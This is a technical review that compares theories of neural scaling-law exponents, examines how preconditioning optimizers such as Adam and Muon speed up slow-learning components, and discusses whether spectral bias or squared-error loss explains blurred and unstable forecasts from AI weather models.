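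The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but one of its inputs comes from trained networks. One can get β by counting pairs of tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to get γ the same way, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the models trained on the most text. Different kinds of model, including one that isn't a transformer, gave consistent values, so γ is probably a property of the text. Still, the experiment partly uses how a model's loss depends on context to predict how loss depends on the amount of training data.

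Cagnetta and colleagues consider fixed-kernel theory a poor guide to language models because these models learn features of syntax and meaning during training, which a fixed kernel can't do. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so a fixed kernel, a shallow network or a table of word counts would learn slowly within the horizon, and the researchers' derivation would fail. They checked that one of their transformers did learn quickly within the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, its loss approached its floor faster than their law predicts for the total loss.

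This is a good reason not to predict a language model's exponents from its kernel before training. Sparse parity is another, since transformers learned it from far fewer examples than any fixed kernel would need. But the objection applies less to the work of Nikolaou and colleagues, who measured a kernel that changes during training. The two accounts could describe the same process, because correlations between distant words are weak signals and models learn them late. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that spectral modes may correspond to levels of linguistic structure, but nobody has shown that distant correlations belong to modes with small eigenvalues.

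The experiments also cover only a small range. The horizon reached a few tens of tokens, a few sentences at most, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent for WikiText should change once the training set is large enough to push the horizon past that point.

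### Exponents that come from the architecture

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text at all. They propose that the loss of a large, well-trained language model is

L = A/t^(1/3) + B/m + D/ℓ + L₀,

where t is training time, m is the width of the network, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a step with half the learning rate counts half as much. Different data or a different design would change the coefficients A, B and D but not the powers. Liu and Gore attribute each power to its own mechanism.

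The one-third power in training time comes from softmax, the function at the end of a language model that turns each token's score into a probability. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the odds between two tokens depend exponentially on the gap between their scores. To predict a token with near certainty, a model has to raise that token's score far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent with an expansion from statistical physics, but a simpler argument about near ties gives the same result.

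Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall scale s of its scores. Where the best token is clearly ahead, the loss shrinks exponentially as s grows. Where the top two tokens are nearly tied, the loss stays large until s is large enough to separate them. The share of cases that are still too close is proportional to 1/s, and so is the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then proportional to 1/s², which gives

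ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3).

As in the spectral account, this power law is a sum of exponentials with many different rates. But here the rates depend on how close the top scores are to each other, not on the eigenvalues of a kernel, and the data doesn't have to follow a power law.

Liu and colleagues tested the derivation on a one-layer network with 128 classes. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about one third when the correct probabilities were concentrated on a few classes, but almost exponentially when they were spread evenly. The exponent was also about one third when the inputs had a power-law structure, and in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

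The argument does depend on the data containing near ties. If every correct answer led by at least some fixed margin, the same calculation would give a loss that falls roughly as 1/t. "Universal" therefore means that the exponent doesn't depend on most details of the data. The power law also holds only while s is large but still well below the scale of the correct probabilities. For a language model's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues put the lower limit for s at about 4.55 and the scale of real text at 6.87 or more. Unless the true scale is much higher than 6.87, this range leaves little room for a long power law. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume normally distributed scores.

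The inverse law for width comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature vectors then have to overlap, so each active feature disturbs the readings of the others. If many more than m unit vectors share m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. At a width of 1,024, the typical overlap is about 0.03 and its square about 0.001. The error grows in proportion to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves the error.

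Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a small network that compresses a list of features into m dimensions and then reconstructs it. They controlled the strength of superposition with a penalty on the weights. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features and ignored the rest. If the frequency of the ith most common feature was i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss fell as m^(−(α−1)). This loss came from the ignored features, just as the loss in the spectral account comes from a tail of unlearned modes. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several quite different frequency distributions.

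Even under strong superposition, the exponent can depend on the data. In the same experiments, it was about 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever was larger, so it depended on α only when α exceeded 1.5. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, well below that threshold. If language models ignored rare tokens, as in weak superposition, extra width would hardly help at this α. It clearly does help, so the simplest "common features first" account can't explain the effect of width.

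Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the final layer's token vectors shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91). This analysis treats tokens as the features, but a model also has to represent many things more abstract than tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that these measurements support one interpretation of the final layer but don't identify what makes the loss scale in the network as a whole. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the model's width or the statistics of its features.

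The inverse law for depth has a simpler explanation. According to Liu and Gore, most layers of a language model make similar, small updates. If the errors of ℓ layers are independent, averaging them leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. They say the error would instead fall as 1/ℓ³ if the layers approximated one smooth process in ever finer steps. They report that measurements on language models support the averaging law.

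Together, these laws give exponents for model size and compute. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times the parameters and halves the part of the loss that comes from the architecture. The exponent for model size is therefore one third. If developers split compute optimally between model size and training data, the two should grow equally fast, and the loss above the floor should fall as compute to the power of −1/6, which means that halving it takes 64 times the compute.

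### How well do the fixed exponents fit?

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three sets of language models. These came from Pythia, which has eight model sizes with saved checkpoints, Chinchilla, the 2022 study that still influences how developers balance model size and data, and Farseer, a newer set of scaling experiments. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| Models | Points kept | Time or data (predicted 0.33) | Width (predicted 1) | Depth (predicted 1) | Parameters (predicted 0.33) |
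|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four sizes | all but the earliest checkpoints | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The result for training time and data is the most convincing. Three independent sets of models give exponents close to one third, and the Pythia curves for different sizes coincide once each model's final loss is subtracted. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In Pythia, the spread of the scores at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), as the softmax theory predicts, but then stopped growing while the loss continued along the same power law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights. They also saw this in their small network but can't yet derive the exponent for it.

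The exponents for width and depth are less certain. The Pythia fit has three unknowns and only six final losses, and Liu and Gore accept that it is less conclusive. In Farseer, width and depth always grow in proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. That leaves Chinchilla, where the depth exponent has a large uncertainty and the width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. The earlier estimate of 0.91 ± 0.04 is also about two standard errors below 1. In Farseer, the exponent for parameters is three standard errors below one third. These deviations are small, and the formula may hold only for very large models, but they count against the exponents being exactly fixed.

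The choice of data points could also have improved the formula's fit. For Chinchilla and Farseer, Liu and Gore removed the runs with the least data or the highest loss. They chose how many to remove by minimizing the uncertainty of the coefficients with the exponents fixed at their predicted values. Leaving out poorly trained models is reasonable because the formula isn't meant to apply to them. But this criterion tends to keep the points that fit the formula, so refitting the same points with free exponents isn't a fully independent check.

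We couldn't identify the mechanism even from a perfect match. In the fixed-kernel theory, a and b are the exponents of the power laws by which the eigenvalues and the target's power fall from mode to mode. If a is close to 1 and b is 4/3, the theory's simplest formulas give exponents of one third for training time, data and model size, and one sixth for compute, the same values that Liu and Gore predict. Their case therefore depends on whether the exponents stay the same when the data changes. None of the fits tests this, because none varies only the training text.

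### Power laws without power-law data

A scaling law may not require a power law in the data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. In a random walk, each token is a point on a network and the next token is one of its neighbours, so researchers can decide exactly what structure the data has.

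Liu and Gore cite this result in support of their view. It refutes the claim that scaling laws always get their power laws from the data, but it doesn't refute the spectral account, because a network can produce a power-law spectrum from data that has no power law. For points spread evenly around a circle, for example, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel fall as 1/k² because the kernel has a kink. Finding out whether the same happens on random walks would require measuring the kernel of a transformer trained on them.

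The result doesn't fully support fixed exponents either. Liu and colleagues say that neither this work nor their own theory of superposition explains why the exponent for training time is so small in language models. They offer the softmax theory as an explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues accept that power laws can arise in other ways and stress that their theory concerns natural language.

### Where the predictions differ

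The clearest conflict is over the exponent for data, which Cagnetta and colleagues predict to be 0.14 to 0.19 and Liu and Gore predict to be 0.33. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right at different stages of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, softmax has little effect and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the predictions become concentrated and the exponent becomes 0.33.

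This proposal has two problems. First, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text, rather than measuring the early part of one long training run, and they meant the text to be the only limit on each model's performance. Second, the order of the stages is doubtful. If limited text and slow softmax training both add to the loss, the part that shrinks more slowly should eventually be the larger one. With 1,000 times as much text and training, a part with an exponent of 0.185 falls to 28% of its original size, and a part with an exponent of one third falls to 10%. The loss should therefore follow the law with the smaller exponent late in training, not early.

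Part of the conflict may come from how each group treats the loss that no model can remove (the floor). On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the true exponent times the share of the loss that is still removable. If the true exponent is one third and half of the loss is removable, the slope is 0.17, which is within Cagnetta and colleagues' range. Liu and Gore subtract a floor. Cagnetta and colleagues include one in their derivation, but they fit γ to the loss itself and rescale their curves without subtracting the floor. A floor above zero would make both their predicted and measured exponents too small. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which assumed a floor of zero and found an exponent of 0.095. Fitting both formulas to the same loss curves, with the same treatment of the floor, would show how much of the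 disagreement remains.

Other experiments could separate all three accounts.

| Experiment | Spectral account | Statistics of the text | Fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how quickly correlations in the text fade with distance | The exponent changes if the target's spread over the modes changes | The exponent changes with γ/(2β) | Only the coefficients change |
| Repeat the same text instead of adding new text | Slow modes improve until the text no longer determines them | The horizon doesn't grow, so gains soon stop | The loss keeps falling if the text is varied enough |
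| Replace softmax over the whole vocabulary | The exponent changes only if the spectra change | The exponent stays the same if learning within the horizon is still fast | The exponent for training time can change |

The most important practical question is whether repeating text helps. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits current models more than the supply of new text does, so developers who run out of text could keep making progress by reusing it. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a second pass over the same text can't reveal correlations that were too weak to detect on the first.

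Changing the text is the most direct test of whether exponents are fixed. The closest existing comparison is between TinyStories and WikiText, but their predicted exponents differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028. A better experiment would use artificial text, so that researchers could set γ and β separately and make the predicted exponents differ by a factor of two or more.

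## Can a better optimizer speed up the slow components?

Preconditioning can speed up slow modes, and in simple models it improves the scaling exponent for training time. Adam and Muon, two optimizers used for large language models, work partly like preconditioners, and models trained with Adam learn rare words much faster than models trained with plain gradient descent. But nobody has shown that either optimizer's advantage grows with scale in real models, and researchers disagree about why Muon works.

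### Rescaling the steps

A preconditioner divides the step along each mode by a chosen number. Dividing the step along mode k by the square root of its eigenvalue λₖ changes the mode's speed from λₖ to √λₖ, so a mode that was 10,000 times slower than the fastest one becomes 100 times slower.

In the worked case from the theory of scaling laws, the eigenvalues λₖ fall as k^(−2), the target's power falls as k^(−1.5), and the loss falls as t^(−0.25). Dividing each eigenvalue by its square root turns k^(−2) into k^(−1). The network then learns about t modes by time t instead of about √t, so the loss falls as t^(−0.5). Halving the loss takes 4 times as much training instead of 16, or 16 times as much compute instead of 64 if developers choose the best model size. If each eigenvalue were divided by λₖ instead, the network would learn every mode at the same rate, and the loss would fall exponentially.

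This speedup lasts only until data or model size becomes the limit. With 1,000 examples, a fixed kernel can learn about 1,000 modes. Plain gradient descent gets that far after about a million units of time, and the square-root version after about 1,000, but both end at the same loss. A model with only 1,000 features has the same limit. If every step uses new examples, the number of examples grows in proportion to t, so the data law for the worked case, p^(−0.5), prevents the loss from falling faster than t^(−0.5) under any preconditioner.

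Preconditioning also speeds up the learning of any noise in the slow modes, so training may have to stop sooner.

### What Adam, Shampoo and Muon do to a gradient

A full preconditioner for a network with a billion weights would be a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, so practical optimizers use substitutes that need less memory and computation. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones.

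For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages cover only the current step, this reduces to sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient determines the direction. Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

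Shampoo treats a layer's gradient as a matrix G. It keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which measure how the rows of G vary with each other and how the columns do, and replaces G with L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). SOAP, a later optimizer based on Shampoo, uses L and R only to find a better set of axes, then runs Adam along them.

Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and doesn't store L or R. It updates the layer with UVᵀ, which has the same singular directions as M but singular values of 1. Shampoo without running averages gives exactly the same update.

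Muon and sign descent give different updates for the two-by-two gradient G with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Its singular values are 10, for a pattern in which all four weights change together, and 0.1, for a pattern in which the diagonal weights rise while the others fall. Gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the strong pattern as along the weak one. Muon replaces G with the matrix whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both patterns in equal amounts. Sign descent replaces G with a matrix of ones, because all four entries are positive, and that matrix contains none of the weak pattern. If G were diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1, sign descent and Muon would give the same update.

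In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iteration. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round of the standard version multiplies a small singular value by about 3.44. Five rounds multiply it by about 480, so a singular value that starts below a few thousandths of the matrix's overall size stays well below 1.

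### Rare words as slow modes

In ordinary text, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, a pattern called Zipf's law. Rare words together make up much of the text, even though each one appears seldom. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

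They explain this with a simplified model in which each word has its own weight, w, and its own loss, ½w². The total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the word's frequency, π. Gradient descent multiplies a word's weight by 1 − ηπ at each step, so the frequency acts as an eigenvalue, and the most common word limits the learning rate for all words. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient, so a word's frequency doesn't affect how fast its weight changes.

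Kunstner and his co-authors tested whether rarity itself causes the problem by adding rare classes to a set of handwritten digit images. The original ten classes had about 5,000 images each. The researchers added about 10,000 classes with five images each, marked by a "barcode" in the corner. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the half of the data in rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. Gradient descent used all the data at every step, so random sampling can't explain the result. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved stochastic gradient descent. The researchers do not claim that rarity is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they note that gradient descent learns rare classes quickly if the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

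*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) derives how the gap between the two methods grows with vocabulary size d. The paper studies a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it, using squared error, and whose eigenvalues are the token frequencies. Under Zipf's law, gradient descent needs on the order of d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the removable loss to a fraction ε of its initial value. Sign descent needs on the order of √d steps if the step size suits the length of the run.

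According to the large-vocabulary formulas, both methods need fewer than 100 steps to remove half of the loss when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. To remove 90%, gradient descent needs about 5,700 steps and sign descent about 210. Each tenfold increase in gradient descent steps removes the same amount of loss, about 22% of the initial value, so the loss does not follow a power law in training time. The power-law derivation fails here because the target's power falls as 1/k, too slowly for its sum to stay finite as the vocabulary grows. The predictions came close to the measured curves on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

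Gradient descent scales better than sign descent on some other data. If token frequencies fell as 1/k², the number of steps gradient descent needs would no longer depend on vocabulary size, but the number sign descent needs would still grow as √d. Kunstner and Bach therefore conclude that the better algorithm depends on the data.

Muon also seems to help with rare items. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified Muon without momentum on a linear classifier. Its example has three classes, making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Gradient descent learns the component for the most common class about twice as fast as the one for the rarest. The simplified Muon increases all three components by 0.01 per step, and they reach their final values after about 80, 71 and 62 steps, so the rarest class finishes first.

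Muon was also tested on image classifiers, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones. It did about as well as the other optimizers on the common classes and better on the rare ones, especially early in training. In the linear model, the simplified Muon learns faster than gradient descent, but both reach the same solution if training continues long enough.

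*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* links Muon's advantage over Adam to more balanced learning of rare associations. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work. An associative memory stores pairs, such as a question and its answer. If every step uses all the data, simplified Muon strengthens every pair at the same rate, however rare it is. Training on small batches weakens this balance, because simplified Muon can't strengthen a pair that is missing from the batch.

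With two pairs, the balance is lost if more than half the batches contain only the common pair. If the rare pair makes up 1% of the data, this happens when batches have fewer than 69 examples. If it makes up a millionth of the data, keeping the balance takes batches of about 700,000 examples. Chen and his co-authors predict that, near the solution and with some wrong answers in the data, Muon's speed depends on the square root of a pair's frequency, while the speed of stochastic gradient descent depends on the frequency itself.

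### The dispute over why Muon works

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Allocation* that Muon works because its steps suit the loss landscape better than Adam's. They paused transformer training at various points and split each weight matrix's averaged gradient into its singular directions. For each rank (the strongest direction in every matrix, then the next strongest, and so on), they measured which step size would lower the loss most on text not used to compute the gradient.

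The strongest directions tolerated only small steps, while most others tolerated steps several times larger. Gradient descent takes its largest steps in the strongest directions, because its step is proportional to the singular value. Adam partly corrects this, and Muon gives every direction the same step. Wu and his co-authors reasoned that Muon's steps were still too small in the weaker directions, so they designed SAMuon, a variant that enlarges them. On models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, SAMuon reached Muon's final loss with 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens.

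Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Muon is Not That Special* that the exact singular values hardly matter. They built an optimizer called Kaon that keeps the gradient's singular directions but replaces the singular values with noise. It closely matched Muon on language models of about GPT-2's size. Another of their optimizers, Freon, replaces each singular value σ with a multiple of σ^(1−2c), so c = 0 gives gradient descent and c = 1/2 gives Muon. Freon also matched Muon when c was about 2/3. At that setting, a direction whose singular value is a thousandth of another's gets a step ten times as large.

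They explain Muon's success by its step size. An update that departs from the gradient direction reduces the loss more slowly at first, but it may go further before the loss starts to rise. It helps only if the step is long enough to use that extra distance. In a model with random features, they found that Muon's advantage came from keeping its step size close to optimal, not from any ideal set of singular values.

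Kaon is good evidence against explanations that require all the singular values to be equal. It is weaker evidence against Wu and colleagues' explanation, because Kaon also stops the strongest directions from dominating. If Kaon's random values are unrelated to the original ones, strong and weak directions get about the same average step over many updates, as they do under Muon. The Freon result even agrees with the measured step sizes, since both support larger steps in weak directions.

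The groups agree that gradient descent puts too much of each step into the strongest directions. When Shumaylov and colleagues removed these directions by setting the largest 5% of the singular values to zero, and left the rest alone, the result was better than gradient descent but worse than Muon. The groups still disagree about whether a carefully chosen spectrum can beat Muon or only match it. SAMuon's savings suggest that it can, but they come from its inventors' own tests on one benchmark. Comparing SAMuon, Freon and Kaon on the same models, with equal tuning, would be more convincing.

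### Singular values of a gradient and modes of a function

Muon equalizes the singular values of each layer's update separately, while spectral bias concerns the modes of the function that the whole network computes. In some simple models, the singular directions of the update match these modes. In Vasudeva and colleagues' classifier, the singular directions are the principal components of the data, so equal steps along them also mean equal progress on each component.

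In *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for matrix factorization, where the task is to find a matrix U for which UUᵀ equals a given matrix. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, the ratio of the given matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. Sign descent needs at least (κ − 1)/4 steps in the hardest cases. For simplified Muon with a step size that shrinks steadily, the number of steps doesn't depend on κ.

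In the classic curve-fitting problem, however, Muon barely changes how fast the network learns each mode. An example is a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output that learns sin(x) + sin(10x). The first layer's weights form a single column and the last layer's a single row, so each layer's update has only one nonzero singular value. Muon can therefore change the update's length but not its direction. Apart from the balance between the two layers, this is ordinary gradient descent with a different step size, and it does not specifically speed up the learning of sin(10x).

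Large language models lie between these cases. Their matrices have thousands of singular values, but each layer's gradient combines the effects of many modes of the whole network. Wu and his co-authors measured step sizes along directions in weight space, so we can't tell from their results which modes of the learned function Muon speeds up. The evidence on rare words is more directly related to the learned function because it comes from comparing losses on different groups of words. But that evidence is about Adam, and developers often use Adam for the token embeddings even when they train the other matrices with Muon.

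### Exponents, constants and large models

An optimizer that needs 24% fewer tokens at every scale improves the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent. If the removable loss falls as t^(−0.25), the optimizer lowers that loss by about 7% at any given number of tokens. A better exponent gives savings that grow with scale. In the worked case, square-root preconditioning saves 90% of the steps in a 100-step run and 99% in a 10,000-step run.

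Paquette and colleagues show that Muon can improve the exponent in a linear model whose weights form a matrix. If the batch is large compared with the matrix's width, Muon learns each mode at a rate proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, whatever the mode's direction. Sign descent does the same only if the modes line up with individual weights. If the modes point in random directions, sign descent learns each one at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue itself, as gradient descent does. For the worked case, their formulas for the time to reach a target loss correspond to exponents of 0.5 for Muon and 0.25 for sign descent, as in the simple calculation above.

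A better exponent doesn't always make Muon faster, because its steps also add noise to every mode. When the eigenvalues fall more slowly than k^(−2), the combined noise from the weak modes grows with the size of the matrix, and Muon needs a smaller learning rate. The table shows which method reaches a given loss sooner in large matrices with modes in random directions, when both use large batches and a constant learning rate. In the table, eigenvalues fall as k^(−a) and the target's power falls as k^(−b).

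| Eigenvalues | Target | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| a > 2 | b < 2a + 1 | Muon |
| a > 2 | b > 2a + 1 | About equal |
| 1 < a < 2 | b < 3a − 1 | Sign descent for a rough fit, Muon for a precise one |
| 1 < a < 2 | b > 3a − 1 | Sign descent |
| a < 1 | b < a + 1 | Sign descent for a rough fit, about equal for a precise one |
| a < 1 | b > a + 1 | Sign descent |

If all the eigenvalues are equal, the methods differ in speed by at most a factor of about two. With small batches, Muon speeds up only the strongest modes, because noise hides the others. Chen and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the noise is much larger than the gradient and equally strong in all directions, Muon's average update is a rescaled gradient with no preconditioning.

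These results come from models that don't learn features, and no comparable evidence exists for language models. SAMuon's savings cover only an eightfold range of model sizes, which is too narrow to show whether the optimizer improves the exponent or only the constant. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW on models with billions of parameters, but Shumaylov and colleagues point to benchmarks in which the gains shrank once researchers tuned the competing optimizers properly. Equalizing the eigenvalues might also leave the exponent unchanged if softmax is what slows training.

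Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA ran one of the largest published comparisons of Muon and AdamW. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and had fewer sudden jumps in loss. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics tests, compared with 79.7 for AdamW, but their average scores on coding tests were practically the same.

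They also trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with batches twice as large. The model trained with Muon scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Separately, on another model with 30 billion parameters, an improved SOAP was slightly better than Muon. Before the improvements, SOAP had failed on a model with 8 billion parameters because it rescaled new gradients with out-of-date statistics.

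The models differed in architecture and training length, so these results can't give a scaling exponent for each optimizer. Khona and his co-authors also matched the typical size of the updates across optimizers instead of tuning each one fully. Their clearest finding is that Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let developers spread each step over more chips and finish training sooner on the same number of tokens.

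## Which failures of trained networks does spectral bias explain?

Spectral bias probably contributes to several failures of trained networks, but it is rarely the only cause. Weather models blur fine detail mainly because training to minimize squared error favors blurred forecasts, and time-series models miss rapid variation partly because of how they group their inputs. In artificial tests, classifiers that rely on the simplest cue prefer slowly varying functions. Image classifiers' uneven robustness to corruptions involves a different kind of frequency. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one suspected cause at a time. For example, a new input encoding removed most of the error in physics-informed networks and in a toy value function.

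### Weather forecasts that lose fine detail

A learned weather model takes a map of the atmosphere's current state and outputs a map for a few hours later. For longer forecasts, it receives its own output as the next input, which is called a rollout. GraphCast, for example, moves forward six hours per step and outputs about 86 million numbers each step. Such models match or beat physics-based forecasts on standard scores, but their maps are too smooth, so the storms they predict are too weak. Researchers measure the smoothing by wavenumber, the number of oscillations around the globe. Wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km.

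Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, blame spectral bias. They found that the forecasts of GraphCast and other models had the wrong spectrum at fine scales from the first step. To explain this, they analyse a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, in which the gradient at frequency k is roughly proportional to

A(k) exp(−|πk/2w|),

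where A(k) is the size of the remaining error at that frequency and w is one of the network's weights. Both factors are small at fine scales. In their idealized atmosphere, the largest scale has about a million times as much power as the smallest, so A(k) is tiny at the smallest scale even before the network has learned anything.

This derivation covers a function of a single number, where k is the function's frequency. A weather model's input is a whole map, and the missing detail is in its output map, so the exponential factor doesn't carry over directly. The argument about A(k) applies better, but the slowness it predicts comes from the spectrum of the data, as in Wang and Pehlevan's theory of image generators. It doesn't require the network to be biased toward low frequencies.

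The main rival explanation is the loss. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it once for the storm it missed and again for the storm it invented. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how it leads to blur. Suppose the true pattern at some scale has variance 1, and the forecast has amplitude σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

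σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has half the true amplitude and a quarter of the true energy, for an error of 0.75. A forecast with a realistic amplitude has an error of 1, the same as a forecast that leaves the pattern out entirely.

Even a perfectly trained network would therefore blur its forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic and its smallest features become unpredictable first, so the blur should spread to larger features as the forecast extends further ahead.

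Subich and his co-authors tested this by changing the loss. For each wavenumber, their version is

(Aₓ − Aᵧ)² + 2 max(Aₓ², Aᵧ²)(1 − ρ),

where Aₓ and Aᵧ are the amplitudes of the forecast and the truth. A weaker forecast no longer reduces the second term, so the best amplitude is the true one, whatever the correlation. They fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss for about 26 GPU-days. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The new model had no such loss, but in long forecasts it had too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km. Subich and colleagues describe this as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, although the two numbers mark different faults. The model also stopped underestimating the strength of tropical cyclones, while its errors in their position stayed about the same.

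This is strong evidence that the loss causes much of the blur, because the architecture stayed the same and the fine-tuning was short. It doesn't rule out slow learning as another cause. In the same paper, a coarser GraphCast's amplitude at 400 km dropped early in training and then rose gradually, closely tracking the correlation. The network learned to suppress this scale before it learned to predict it. Correlation can be low because the atmosphere is unpredictable or because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet, and training on squared error blurs the forecast in either case. Comparing a model's correlation at each scale with an independent estimate of how predictable that scale is would help separate these two causes.

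A comparison of ten models also suggests that the training loss causes forecasts to lose fine detail. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found that all seven models trained on squared error lost fine-scale energy as the forecast went on. By day 5 they had less than half the true energy at scales of about 500 km, and by day 15 at about 1,300 km. The three models trained with other losses kept their fine-scale energy. On day 1, the spectra of nearly all ten models were close to the true spectrum, which suggests that the networks could represent fine detail and lost it only as it became unpredictable.

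This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Subich and colleagues that GraphCast already smooths significantly after six hours. The difference may come partly from the variables, since Garg and colleagues mainly examined wind and pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, while Subich and colleagues averaged over everything the model predicts. The ten models also differ in architecture and training data. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) cautions that comparisons between existing models don't isolate the effect of the loss.

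The double-penalty account fits the results for physics-based models in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), which had the most realistic spectra but slightly larger errors than the learned models. But the loss doesn't explain every spectral fault. *FastNet* (2025) reports that a spectral loss limited the smoothing in its model but left an unphysical rise in the spectrum at the finest scales, which may come from the architecture.

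### Simulations that become unstable

Besides blurring over a long rollout, some models produce values that grow without limit or a climate that drifts away from the real one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also attribute this to spectral bias, because in a turbulent flow errors at fine scales spread to large ones.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own experiments suggest that spectral bias is only part of the problem. In a two-layer idealized atmosphere, they first penalized errors in the fine part of the spectrum. The spectrum after one step then matched the truth down to the smallest scales, but over a long run the error grew faster than without the penalty. Adding a more accurate time-stepping scheme slowed the growth for about 30 days, but the forecast still became unphysical by about day 60. It stayed stable for 300,000 simulated days only after they added a third component, which adjusts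 the network's last layers every two days to keep the spectrum realistic. They also acknowledge that GraphCast's instability may have some other cause. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) extends the spectral penalty to the rate at which the flow changes.

Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine weather models for two simulated years each. GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's model, became unstable, starting with excess energy at small scales that then spread to larger ones. The stable models' forecasts tended to be smoother than real weather, and most of that smoothness was present from the start of the run.

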